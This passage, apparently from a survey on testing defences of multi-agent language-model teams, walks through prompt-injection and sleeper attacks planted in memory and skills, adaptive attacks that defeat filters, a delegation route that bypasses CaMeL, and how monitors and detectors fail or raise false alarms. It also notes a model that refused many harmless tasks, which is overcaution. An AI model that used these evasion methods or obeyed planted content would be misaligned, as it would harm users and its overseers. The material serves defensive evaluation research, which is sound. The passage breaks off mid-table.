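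*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven baselines, including the plain Beta score with a uniform prior, with a defence that also checks the quality of each current answer. In teams of ten, three malicious agents built up good reputations and then attacked. On 100 programming tasks, the MiniRep defence beat the best baseline in five of eight conditions and tied in two. The margins were one to three tasks, so chance could explain them.

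Reputation also could have little effect on the result of that experiment, because every method chose the final program mainly by whether it passed the examples supplied with the task. An attacker with an excellent reputation gains little if its program fails those examples. A test of a reputation system needs some tasks where no such check is available.

### Do message checks expose a turncoat?

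*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence can expose camouflaged agents by combining two layers. The first, A-Trust, estimates whether each message breaks any of six standards, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. It does this using a language model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. The second layer records each agent's violations. According to the paper, the first layer blocks hostile messages, while the record reveals even short bursts of malicious activity.

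In their experiment on agent records, they removed any agent with violations in more than 80 percent of its messages over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every malicious agent in every setting and removed no benign ones. One of the attacks makes a team refuse its tasks. On one set of questions with agents in a chain, it succeeded 90.3 percent of the time without a defence, 20.8 percent with message checks alone, and 1.8 percent with both message checks and agent records.

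But these agents attacked persistently. None built up trust first or mixed attacks with long stretches of good work. The claim about camouflage comes from an appendix discussion, where the researchers leave new attacks on their system for future work.

The removal rule would also miss short bursts of hostile messages. If an agent sends one message per query, the rule removes it only when at least 17 of its last 20 messages are violations. If it sends ten hostile messages followed by ten ordinary ones, only half of the 20 are hostile. An agent that attacked in every second message could continue almost indefinitely, since the filter wrongly flags only about 7 to 10 percent of ordinary messages.

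The argument for the message filter is stronger. The filter judges each message without regard to the sender's reputation, so an agent that turns hostile gains nothing from its good record. In the main experiments, the filter caught between 77 and 90 percent of hostile messages, and there is no obvious reason why the same messages would be harder to catch if they were sent later. A patient attacker can try again, though. If the filter has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each hostile message, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 67 percent.

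To test the whole claim, an evaluator could run the same attacks starting late, in short bursts and at low frequency. Ideally, the evaluator would report separately how many hostile messages the filter blocks and how many attacks the agent makes before the record leads to its removal.

### Hostile content that waits in memory

A test for a carrier must span more than one task. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for what they call Sleeper Attacks, with 1,896 test cases that include direct attacks for comparison. In a typical case, an agent encounters hostile content while handling one request, and a later, harmless request from the user triggers the attack. The harms include unauthorised payments, account takeovers and leaks of private data.

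The benchmark compares three places where content can persist: the conversation so far, a separate memory, and a library of reusable skills, which are written guides the agent consults for certain tasks. It also compares three kinds of content. A stored instruction tells the agent to do something harmful later. An incomplete instruction first makes the agent ask the user for missing details. A corrupted fact, such as a wrong account number, misdirects an action the user wants.

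The table shows the average attack success rate for seven language models. In the direct attack, the content had to take effect during the same request.

| Hostile content | Direct attack | Conversation | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Incomplete instruction | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

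Resistance to direct attacks was a poor predictor of later resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a stored instruction in 6 percent of direct attacks but in 93 percent of cases where the instruction came through a skill. Corrupted facts were the hardest to notice because the agent's action looked correct. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete a discontinued product from a shop, and the agent carried out the deletion using a product number the attacker had supplied.

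The attack often still worked after more interactions. When the researchers extended the corrupted-fact test to as many as 20 interactions, the success rate fell from 62.7 to 40.7 percent for content in the conversation, but only from 68.5 to 63.1 percent for content in skills.

Some attacks that failed at first succeeded when triggered again. For one model, Qwen3.5-Plus, a corrupted fact that had reached memory led to a successful attack in 61 percent of cases. The researchers then gave the failed cases another trigger in a new session, and the total rose to 94 percent. An evaluator who stops after the first trigger would wrongly credit the defence with stopping many of these attacks. It is safer to record whether the corrupted fact is still stored and to continue with several more tasks.

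The researchers also tried three defences on four of the models. The best one checked tool outputs and screened changes to memory and skills before the agent saved them. It cut the average attack success rate from 31.8 to 16.4 percent.

Most of these tests used simulated tools, but about 40 percent of attacks also succeeded against each of the two models tested in OpenCode, a real coding-agent framework. The benchmark covers agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how far a carrier's mistake would spread through a team. The researchers dropped tasks that agents could not complete even when the user gave the attack instruction directly, so the rates apply only to attacks the agents were capable of carrying out.

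To test a team, the evaluator can plant the content in one agent's memory, run ordinary tasks, and then send the request that triggers it. The evaluator should also check what happens after that agent is isolated. DynaTrust's replacement agent starts without the old private memory, which is the right remedy if the planted content was stored there. But if the content is in shared memory or a shared skill, the replacement may read it and make the same mistake.

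### When the fault moves between agents

A hostile page may affect one programmer today and another tomorrow. In distributed computing, this is called a mobile Byzantine fault. At most *f* participants are faulty at any moment, but the faulty set can change from round to round, so every participant may be faulty at some point in a long run.

The earlier bound of *n* > 3*f* isn't always enough here, because a participant may still hold corrupted data after the attacker has left. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) compares four models of attackers that move between participants. Later papers name these models after the researchers who introduced them. The table's last column applies each bound to the seven-agent coding team.

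| Model | How the attacker moves | Bound for agreement | Faults a team of seven can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman | Along with the messages | *n* > 3*f* | 2 |
| Garay | Between rounds, and a participant can tell afterwards that it was infected | *n* > 4*f* (at first *n* > 6*f*) | 1 |
| Bonnet | Between rounds, and a participant can't tell | *n* > 5*f* | 1 |
| Sasaki | As in Bonnet's model, with a slightly stronger attacker | *n* > 6*f* | 1 |

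*Tight Mobile Byzantine Tolerant Atomic Storage* (2015) proves that the bounds for fixed faults don't hold for storage that several participants read and write when faults move between nodes. The number of faulty nodes, *f*, must be below *n*/2 in Buhrman's model, *n*/3 in Garay's and *n*/4 in the other two, where *n* is the number of nodes that are correct in a given round.

These results describe the carrier well, although, like the bounds for fixed faults, they don't predict how a team of language models will behave. In Bonnet's model, after the attacker leaves a participant, that participant runs its correct program on corrupted data, much like an honest programmer agent that follows a poisoned note.

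Comparing Garay's and Bonnet's models also shows the value of knowing who was infected. With two moving faults, a team needs nine members if they can detect a past infection and eleven if they can't. In the coding team, a log of where each stored note came from could help show who was infected.

The worksheet's field for the number of agents therefore needs two entries: how many can be compromised at once, and how many can be compromised over the whole run. A test that plants one fixed attacker sets both to one. If the attack comes from a web page that any of the three programmers may open, the second number is at least three, and higher if they pass the page's contents to other agents.

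## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

In a static attack, the evaluator fixes the attack before the test, and it stays the same whatever the defence does. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. Most of the intermittent attackers described so far were static, since they kept to their schedule even after the defence began to catch them.

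Suppose the coding team filters every web page its programmers read, and an evaluator tries 200 recorded attacks on the filter. If two get through, the attack success rate is 1 percent. A real attacker can publish a page, see that nothing happened, and keep changing the page until an attack gets through. The static test estimates the average success rate over a fixed list, which can be close to zero even if the best attack the attacker can find within its budget nearly always works.

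A high attack success rate on a static test is informative, since a defence that fails against old attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. A low rate is weak evidence of security, especially if the developers had similar attacks available when they built the defence. Yet there is little other evidence for many team defences. Zhou and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues all took their tool and memory attacks from existing collections.

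### What happens when the attacker responds

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The defences included added prompt wording, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that depend on a secret. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

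The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which one agent uses tools for office tasks while the text those tools return contains hostile instructions. An automated search revised each attack based on the result, with up to 800 queries per case. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. PIGuard and PromptGuard are filters. MELON reruns the task without the user's request to check whether the agent makes the same tool calls.

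| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so even an ineffective defence would have got a perfect score. Only the adaptive attack showed that spotlighting helped and PromptGuard made no difference.

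Some defences slowed the attacker down. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. But an automated attacker can easily make 46 queries, and PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. They tested seven defences against five static and six adaptive attacks and took the most successful attack of each kind for each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks rose from 21.7 percent for static attacks to 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

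Those averages don't isolate the effect of adaptation. The static rates come from 420 cases, but the adaptive rates come from 40 that the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. On Qwen3-4B, the worst-case rate rose from 46.2 to 57.5 percent even with no defence to adapt to. Part of the 20-point gap may therefore reflect easier targets or generally stronger attacks.

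The choice of cases can't easily explain the differences between defences, though. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard's worst case went from 5.7 percent in the static test to 50 percent in the adaptive one, while sandwiching only went from 25.5 to 27.5 percent. The static results therefore favour PIGuard, while the adaptive results favour sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive results on Gemini 2.5 Pro favour PIGuard again, with 71 percent against 95 for sandwiching. Their search also allowed up to 800 queries per case, compared with 200 for the corresponding search in the later study. A ranking from an adaptive test therefore applies only to the model, attacker and budget it used.

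Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from having several rounds. In 945 contests across 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or reviewing a paper, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender started afresh each time. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of contests against each model. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9 percent of contests against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini. The rate was still rising when the contests ended.

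More attempts alone would raise the rate somewhat, so the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. With 15 attempts each, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers that couldn't won none.

They also recorded 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67 percent of trials against the same model, but in only 12 percent against the other two. Replaying attacks that worked on one system can therefore make another look safe, even if an attacker could break it with a little practice.

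Some defences lose much less. *ATrust* (2026), unrelated to A-Trust, describes a single-agent defence tested against one automated and one hand-written adaptive attack. These raised the attack success rate from 3.6 percent to 8.3 and 12.1 percent, compared with 50.2 percent for the undefended agent. He, Wang and colleagues also trained their own defence on tasks separate from the test. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful adaptive attack against it worked in 3 of 40 cases, or 7.5 percent. With so few cases, the true rate for attacks of that kind could be from about 3 to 20 percent.

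### What may differ in a team

All of these results concern single models or agents. They show that static tests can mislead, but the rates don't carry over to teams.

A team of agents gives an attacker more ways in than a single model does. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* lists three: messages between agents that bypass filters at the system's edge, shared tools that let one agent use another's privileges, and trust that lets a compromised agent influence the coordinating agent. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that a team can fail even if each agent resists prompt injection on its own.

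A team can also make adaptation harder, because the attacker may have to persuade several agents and a failed attempt may get its agent isolated. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 57 percent of contests against defenders that started fresh each round, but 31 percent against defenders that remembered the conversation. An evaluator who resets the team after every attempt may therefore overstate the risk from an attacker who has to keep dealing with the same agents.

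Direct evidence from teams of agents is limited. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested an attacker that answered correctly during the warm-up, then exploited the trust it had gained. The attack defeated the version of the defence with frozen trust scores on all five models tested, but the version that kept updating its scores largely countered it. The near-benign attacks that exposed weaknesses in embedding-based detectors were also designed with those detectors in mind. But in both cases the researchers planned the attacker's response in advance, so neither study shows what an attacker could find by trying repeatedly.

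### Running an adaptive test

For the coding team, the test could run as follows:

1. Write down what the attacker knows, what it sees after each attempt, and how many attempts it gets.
2. Freeze the defence, including its models, thresholds and prompts. If it learns during a run, freeze the rule it learns by and start every run from the same state.
3. Let the attacker develop its attack on practice tasks.
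4. Run the attack on test tasks that neither the attacker nor the developers have used, allowing further attempts if the threat model does.
5. Repeat the last two steps on the undefended team, with the same budget.
6. Report the success rate after different numbers of attempts, and check the successes by hand.

Freezing the defence matters because if developers fix each weakness as it appears and then report the final score, they are again testing against attacks they have already seen. If they change the defence, they need a new round with fresh test tasks.

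Giving the attacker separate practice tasks tests whether it has learned something it can use elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues instead ran a new search on each test case, which tests whether a working attack exists for that case. Which method is more realistic depends on the deployment. Practice tasks suit an attacker who can build a copy of the coding team but gets only one chance at the real one. If the attacker can submit a feature request every day, it can search on the real team.

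Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which entrants prepared on ten scenarios and then competed on 21 others, all using the model gpt-oss-20b. Attackers won about 20 percent of the 17,584 scored contests.

A single success rate doesn't show how much attackers gain from repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the last two figures would be about 38 and 99 percent. The measured rates rise more slowly, perhaps because some targets are much harder than others, so an evaluator can't work out the rate at a hundred attempts from the rate at one.

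The number of attempts an attacker gets has to fit the team's speed, because 800 attempts at a single question take about as long as running the standard test on 800 questions. Testing fewer questions thoroughly may reveal more than testing many with one attempt each, provided the evaluator reports how the questions were chosen and how uncertain the result is.

Using several attackers also helps. When Jain and colleagues pooled three attacker models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as with the best model alone, although pooling also tripled the number of contests. Step 6 includes a manual check because automated attackers can learn to exploit the scoring. Nasr and colleagues saw one raise its score without achieving a real attack.

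Human testers can find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both humans and an automated search, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. But this compares the combined results of many participants with a single run of the search. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

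A small team that can't afford a competition can still ask someone who didn't build the defence to spend a few days trying to break it. The team should report how many people tried, how experienced they were and how long they spent, because "human testers found nothing" means little without those details.

### How much should the attacker know?

He, Dai and colleagues, who developed A-Trust, argue that an attacker would need access to its trust scores to refine messages that evade it. They call the assumption of such access "overly strong and unrealistic in practice", because the scores stay inside the system. This objection is reasonable for some tests. Someone who controls a web page can't normally read the coding team's internal logs, so a test that provides those logs may exaggerate the danger they pose.

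Since Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883, security designers have generally assumed that an attacker will learn how a system works, and have relied only on keys or other secrets that are easy to change. A defence's code may be public, an employee may leak it, or an attacker may build a similar copy and practise on that. An attacker can also learn about a defence without seeing the scores it assigns. If a programmer agent under the attacker's control stops receiving replies, the attacker can infer that the defence has isolated it.

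Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that keeping a defence secret helps, but not enough. On Llama-3.3-70B, their search beat MELON 76 percent of the time without any description of the defence and 95 percent with full knowledge of it. The human participants didn't know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which many outsiders can't.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the evaluator tests several levels of access and reports them separately:

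| Attacker | What it knows | What it sees after an attempt | Example in the coding team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without feedback | Public documentation | Nothing | Author of a web page |
| Outsider with feedback | Public documentation | Whether the team acted | Contributor to a public project the team maintains |
| Team member | Roles, topology and messages it receives | Replies, and whether it has been cut off | Controlled programmer |
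| Insider | The defence's code and settings | Trust scores and flags | Someone with access to the logs |

The defence's developers don't have to argue about what outsiders can see if it withstands the insider at a realistic budget, or if it fails even against the outsider without feedback. If it fails only against the insider, its security depends on who can read the logs and how well the company protects them.

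*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested its defence against attackers with different levels of knowledge, giving each a budget of ten and 30 scenarios. The defence held in 87 percent of scenarios against an insider with a reconstructed copy of it, and in the same share against an attacker who saw only outputs. The 95 percent interval for each result is 70 to 95 percent. The extra knowledge made no visible difference, but 30 scenarios per attacker are too few to rule out a sizeable one, and the insider might have made more use of its knowledge with a larger budget.

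### Defences that restrict data and permissions

Some defences run outside the language model and limit which actions it can take or which data can influence those actions, rather than trying to recognise attacks. For example, a rule might prevent any agent except the lead from merging code. Persuasive wording can't change such a rule, so these defences might avoid the problem of adaptive attackers altogether.

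Narisetty and colleagues warn that this confidence is premature because the evidence for these defences, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, comes mostly from static benchmarks. They say in their abstract that all of it does, but note in the paper that Progent's developers tested some adaptive attacks. The two larger adaptive studies both left these defences out. Nasr and colleagues did so because in most of their scenarios the agent plans its actions before it sees the hostile text, so the attack is bound to fail. He, Wang and colleagues argued that a fair test needs tasks in which both security and success depend on untrusted text.

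Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small test of Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and repeated the test three times. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and a hand-written attack aimed at the defence succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. With Progent, average task completion under attack fell from 45 to 27 percent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

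The 2.6 percent is encouraging but hard to interpret. Progent uses a language model to write its permissions, and the adaptive attack targeted that model. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that tailoring the attack to that model may also have made it less effective against the agent. They didn't run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to a weaker attack. The average also includes one group of tasks in which no attack worked even without a defence.

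*AgentSys* (2026) reports a similar result for a design that isolates untrusted text and passes only fixed-format data back to the main agent. A hand-written attack and an automated one, both aimed at the defence, had limited success against it with GPT-4o-mini.

CaMeL divides a single agent's work between two models. One sees only the user's request and other trusted information, and writes a program that specifies which tools to call. The other processes untrusted text but can't call tools. A hostile web page can therefore change a value the program uses, or which of its branches runs, but it can't add a step.

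### Does the guarantee hold in a team?

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that this protection can disappear when agents delegate work to one another. They built a team of three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2, in which an orchestrator directed one agent that read a database and another that sent notifications. The orchestrator copied text from the database into its instruction to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Hostile text in the database could therefore make the notification agent send job applicants' data to an outside address, even though each agent was secure by CaMeL's own standard.

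The researchers also prove that the problem affects all teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. They assume that a user can ask for any tool's result and have an agent pass it to another tool or agent. If a parent reads untrusted text, the parent can include that text in an instruction to a child. If the child reads the text, it can return the text to the parent, which can include it in the child's next instruction. In both cases, the child receives untrusted text where it expects a trusted instruction.

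The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions and data. Software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. As a result, the agents' full plan depends only on trusted information.

They compared the two designs on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The table shows the share of the 949 attacks per model and design that succeeded, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agents completed without an attack.

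| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: CaMeL in each agent | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
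| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without a defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and 0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 percent amounts to about nine successes in 4,745 runs, all through the route the researchers had already identified. An attacker who knew about that route would try it every time, so the static results make CaMeL in each agent look much safer than it is.

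The attack success rate of zero for multi-CaMeL also comes only from the benchmark's attacks. For each model, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent for attacks of that kind, but it doesn't measure how often attacks designed against multi-CaMeL would succeed. The claim that multi-CaMeL resists those attacks depends on the proof, which assumes that the software enforces the separation correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the software can miss some indirect dependencies between untrusted text and later values, and an adaptive attacker would look for the ones it misses.

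Multi-CaMeL greatly reduces the share of tasks that some models complete. GPT-4.1 completed 78 percent of tasks without a defence and 25 percent with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 points with no gain in security on this benchmark, because no attack had succeeded against it without the defence. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. With those tasks excluded, it completed 91 percent without a defence and 84 percent with multi-CaMeL.

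The drop in performance also depended on the tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 fell only 8 points, from 87.5 to 79.5 percent. Fable 5 fell from 88.4 to 67.9 percent, a larger drop than on MultiAgentDojo. Most failures on both benchmarks occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when a tool's result showed that one was necessary.

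The guarantee also covers only part of the coding team's threat model. It applies to teams arranged as a tree, so it doesn't extend to programmers who message one another freely or share a memory. It depends on the user's request being trustworthy, so it offers no protection if an attacker can submit feature requests. Even a correctly enforced plan can carry false information. For example, a misleading documentation page could lead a programmer to write insecure code without adding any tool calls.

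An adaptive test of such a defence should therefore include tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted text. For example, the evaluator could ask the coding team to fix whichever bugs users report on a public forum that week, and let the attacker post there. The evaluator would then count how many real bugs the team fixes and how often the attacker gets it to make a harmful change using only actions the defence permits.

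## Scoring: false alarms, base rates and what counts as a successful attack

A detector can have the same error rates in the laboratory and in a deployed team, yet be useful in one and nearly useless in the other. This happens because the base rate, the share of agents that are compromised, differs between the two.

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of malicious agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. An evaluator tests it on 1,000 five-agent teams with one attacker in each. The detector catches 950 attackers and flags 200 of the 4,000 honest agents, so 950 of its 1,150 alarms, or 83 percent, are right. A company then uses it on 5,000 agents, of which one in a thousand is compromised. It catches nearly all of the five attackers but also flags about 250 honest agents, so only about 2 percent of its alarms are right.

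Bayes' rule gives the result for any base rate. If *π* is the share of agents that are compromised, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest agents that it flags, then the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

In the test, this is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or 0.83. In the company, it is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or 0.019.

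Half the alarms are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which means *f* = *πd* / (1 − *π*). With one compromised agent in a thousand, *f* would have to be 0.00095, or a false alarm on about one honest agent in 1,050. That is less than a fiftieth of the detector's current rate. Catching every attacker would raise the precision only from 1.9 to 2.0 percent.

The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 95 percent of attackers.

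| Compromised agents | 5% of honest agents flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent would be right, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore them all. He assumed the number of intrusions rather than measuring it, and evaluators of agent teams mostly have to do the same. They can report precision, the share of alarms that are right, for several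 base rates instead of choosing one.

### High scores from tests full of attacks

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of what agents did. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Tests for ordinary failures have the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99, but warns that precision is this high because 144 of its 165 runs were failures.

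AUC, the measure used earlier to compare G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, doesn't change with the base rate, so it doesn't show how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUC of 88 percent, but if 2 percent of sessions were attacks, it would raise about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The same detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions and 39 percent of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easier to mistake for attacks. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 12 percent with only ordinary harmless sessions and 4 percent with only hard negatives.

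The choice of harmless sessions can change which detector looks better. The researchers tested two models in AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal. On sessions from AgentDojo, its precision at a 2 percent attack rate was 32 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDrift, another benchmark, the order reversed, with 5 percent for Sonnet and 7 percent for Llama.

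An evaluator can at least state the base rate beside the precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, reports precision with a base rate of 8 percent and describes that figure as a rough proxy taken from malicious user requests. Readers who think 8 percent is too high can recalculate the precision if the paper also gives the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*.

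Measuring *f* requires attack-free runs, which the standard planted-attacker test doesn't include. BlindGuard always flags three agents, so in a team without attackers it would isolate three honest ones every time.

### What a false isolation costs

If a detector flags each honest agent in the coding team 5 percent of the time, independently, it will isolate at least one of the seven in about 30 percent of attack-free runs. Losing one of three programmers harms the team less than losing its only tester. In a team that votes, four honest agents can outvote three attackers, but isolating one honest agent produces a tie.

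Detectors that examine every message or tool call give each agent many chances to trigger a false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a monitor that was set to flag 5 percent of harmless calls and raised at least one flag in 59 percent of episodes. That rate might be acceptable if a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but not if it shuts down the agent.

Blocking one of an agent's actions usually disrupts its work less than isolating it, because the agent can still try again. In *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 percent of harmless coding tasks, but agents found another way and completed about as many tasks as before.

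An agent can easily retry when it learns that the defence blocked it, has time to try again, and has another acceptable way to do the job. Retrying doesn't help a reviewer whose only task is to report a security bug if the filter blocks the report because of its subject, since a second version will probably trigger the same alarm. Unlimited retries also help attackers, since each attempt is another chance to get past the monitor.

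Another option is to wait for more evidence before isolating an agent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies for computer networks, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. Requiring two independent alarms from the detector in the opening example would catch 90 percent of attackers and flag 0.25 percent of honest agents. With one compromised agent in a thousand, precision would rise from 2 to 27 percent.

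Assuming that alarms are independent is probably too optimistic for agents. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, flags appeared in 59 percent of episodes, but independent flags would have appeared in about 69 percent, so the flags were clustering in some episodes. An honest agent with an unusual writing style may trigger the second alarm for the same reason as the first. Waiting for a second alarm also gives a real attacker more time.

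### Which honest agents does the defence isolate?

An average false-alarm rate can hide a group of honest agents that the defence nearly always flags. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports such a group in tests of collusion, where several agents secretly work together against the team's purpose. Some agents in the paper's committee discussions were told to collude and refused. A rebuilt version of AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose internal activations differ from those of normal agents, flagged 88 percent of the colluders and 85 percent of the refusers.

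In a group with equal numbers of colluders and refusers, only about 51 percent of those alarms would be right. A test without refusers wouldn't reveal this, because every agent with the instruction would also be a colluder. The refusers were somewhat artificial, since their prompts said they had decided not to take part. An operator might also want an alarm when someone tries to recruit an agent, but isolating the agent that refused would remove one of the team's more reliable members.

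For the coding team, the evaluator should report separate false-isolation rates for at least four groups: honest agents that are right, honest agents that are wrong, honest agents that are right when most of the team is wrong, and agents that an attacker tried and failed to compromise. The evaluator should also report results separately for carriers, which are honest agents with hostile content in their memory. Isolating a carrier may be reasonable, but it shouldn't count as catching a malicious agent.

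### Do papers publish their false alarms?

In a survey of papers up to April 2026, Chu reports that security evaluations consistently give the share of attacks a defence stops but that most omit false alarms. Chu doesn't give a count of those that omit them. Chu describes a defence that stops 95 percent of attacks with a 40 percent false-alarm rate as impractical, and points out that readers of most papers couldn't tell whether a defence had this problem.

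Recent detector papers do better than that. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues checked, four report a false-positive rate and one reports how often the defence makes harmless tasks fail. Another five report precision and recall (the share of attacks caught). A reader can work out the false-alarm rate from those figures and the share of attacks in the test. The remaining paper has no quantitative results.

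Papers differ in what they count as a false alarm. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless runs that its defence blocks. Xu and colleagues report a false-positive rate for detecting malicious agents. Kumal and colleagues report the share of honest agents that DART isolated, which was zero.

Observing no false isolations is strong evidence of a low rate only if the sample is large. DART's result of zero among 19 honest agents is compatible with a true false-isolation rate of up to about 15 percent, assuming the agents behaved independently. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 honest agents with no false isolations.

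Chu's complaint therefore seems too broad for recent work on detectors. But the average false-alarm rate is still not enough to judge a defence, because few tests separate honest agents by type or use a realistic base rate.

### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the most common security measure in the review by Yang and colleagues. Of the 44 evaluation works they audited, 13 compute it themselves. The rate can be a share of runs, agents or messages, so 60 percent in one paper may not be comparable to 60 percent in another.

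Suppose an evaluator runs the coding team ten times without a defence, each time with one programmer trying to get a back door merged. The attacker sends 15 messages per run. In two runs, the lead merges the back door after five of the six other agents have approved it. In four more, two agents approve it but the lead doesn't merge it. In the last four, nobody approves it. Each of the 18 approvals follows from one of the attacker's messages.

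The evaluator then tries two defences. The first requires a security scan before every merge, which stops both merges but doesn't change what the agents believe. The second isolates the attacker after six messages. This cuts approvals from 18 to 9, but all nine occur in two runs, and the lead merges the back door in both.

| What the rate counts | No defence | Security scan | Early isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
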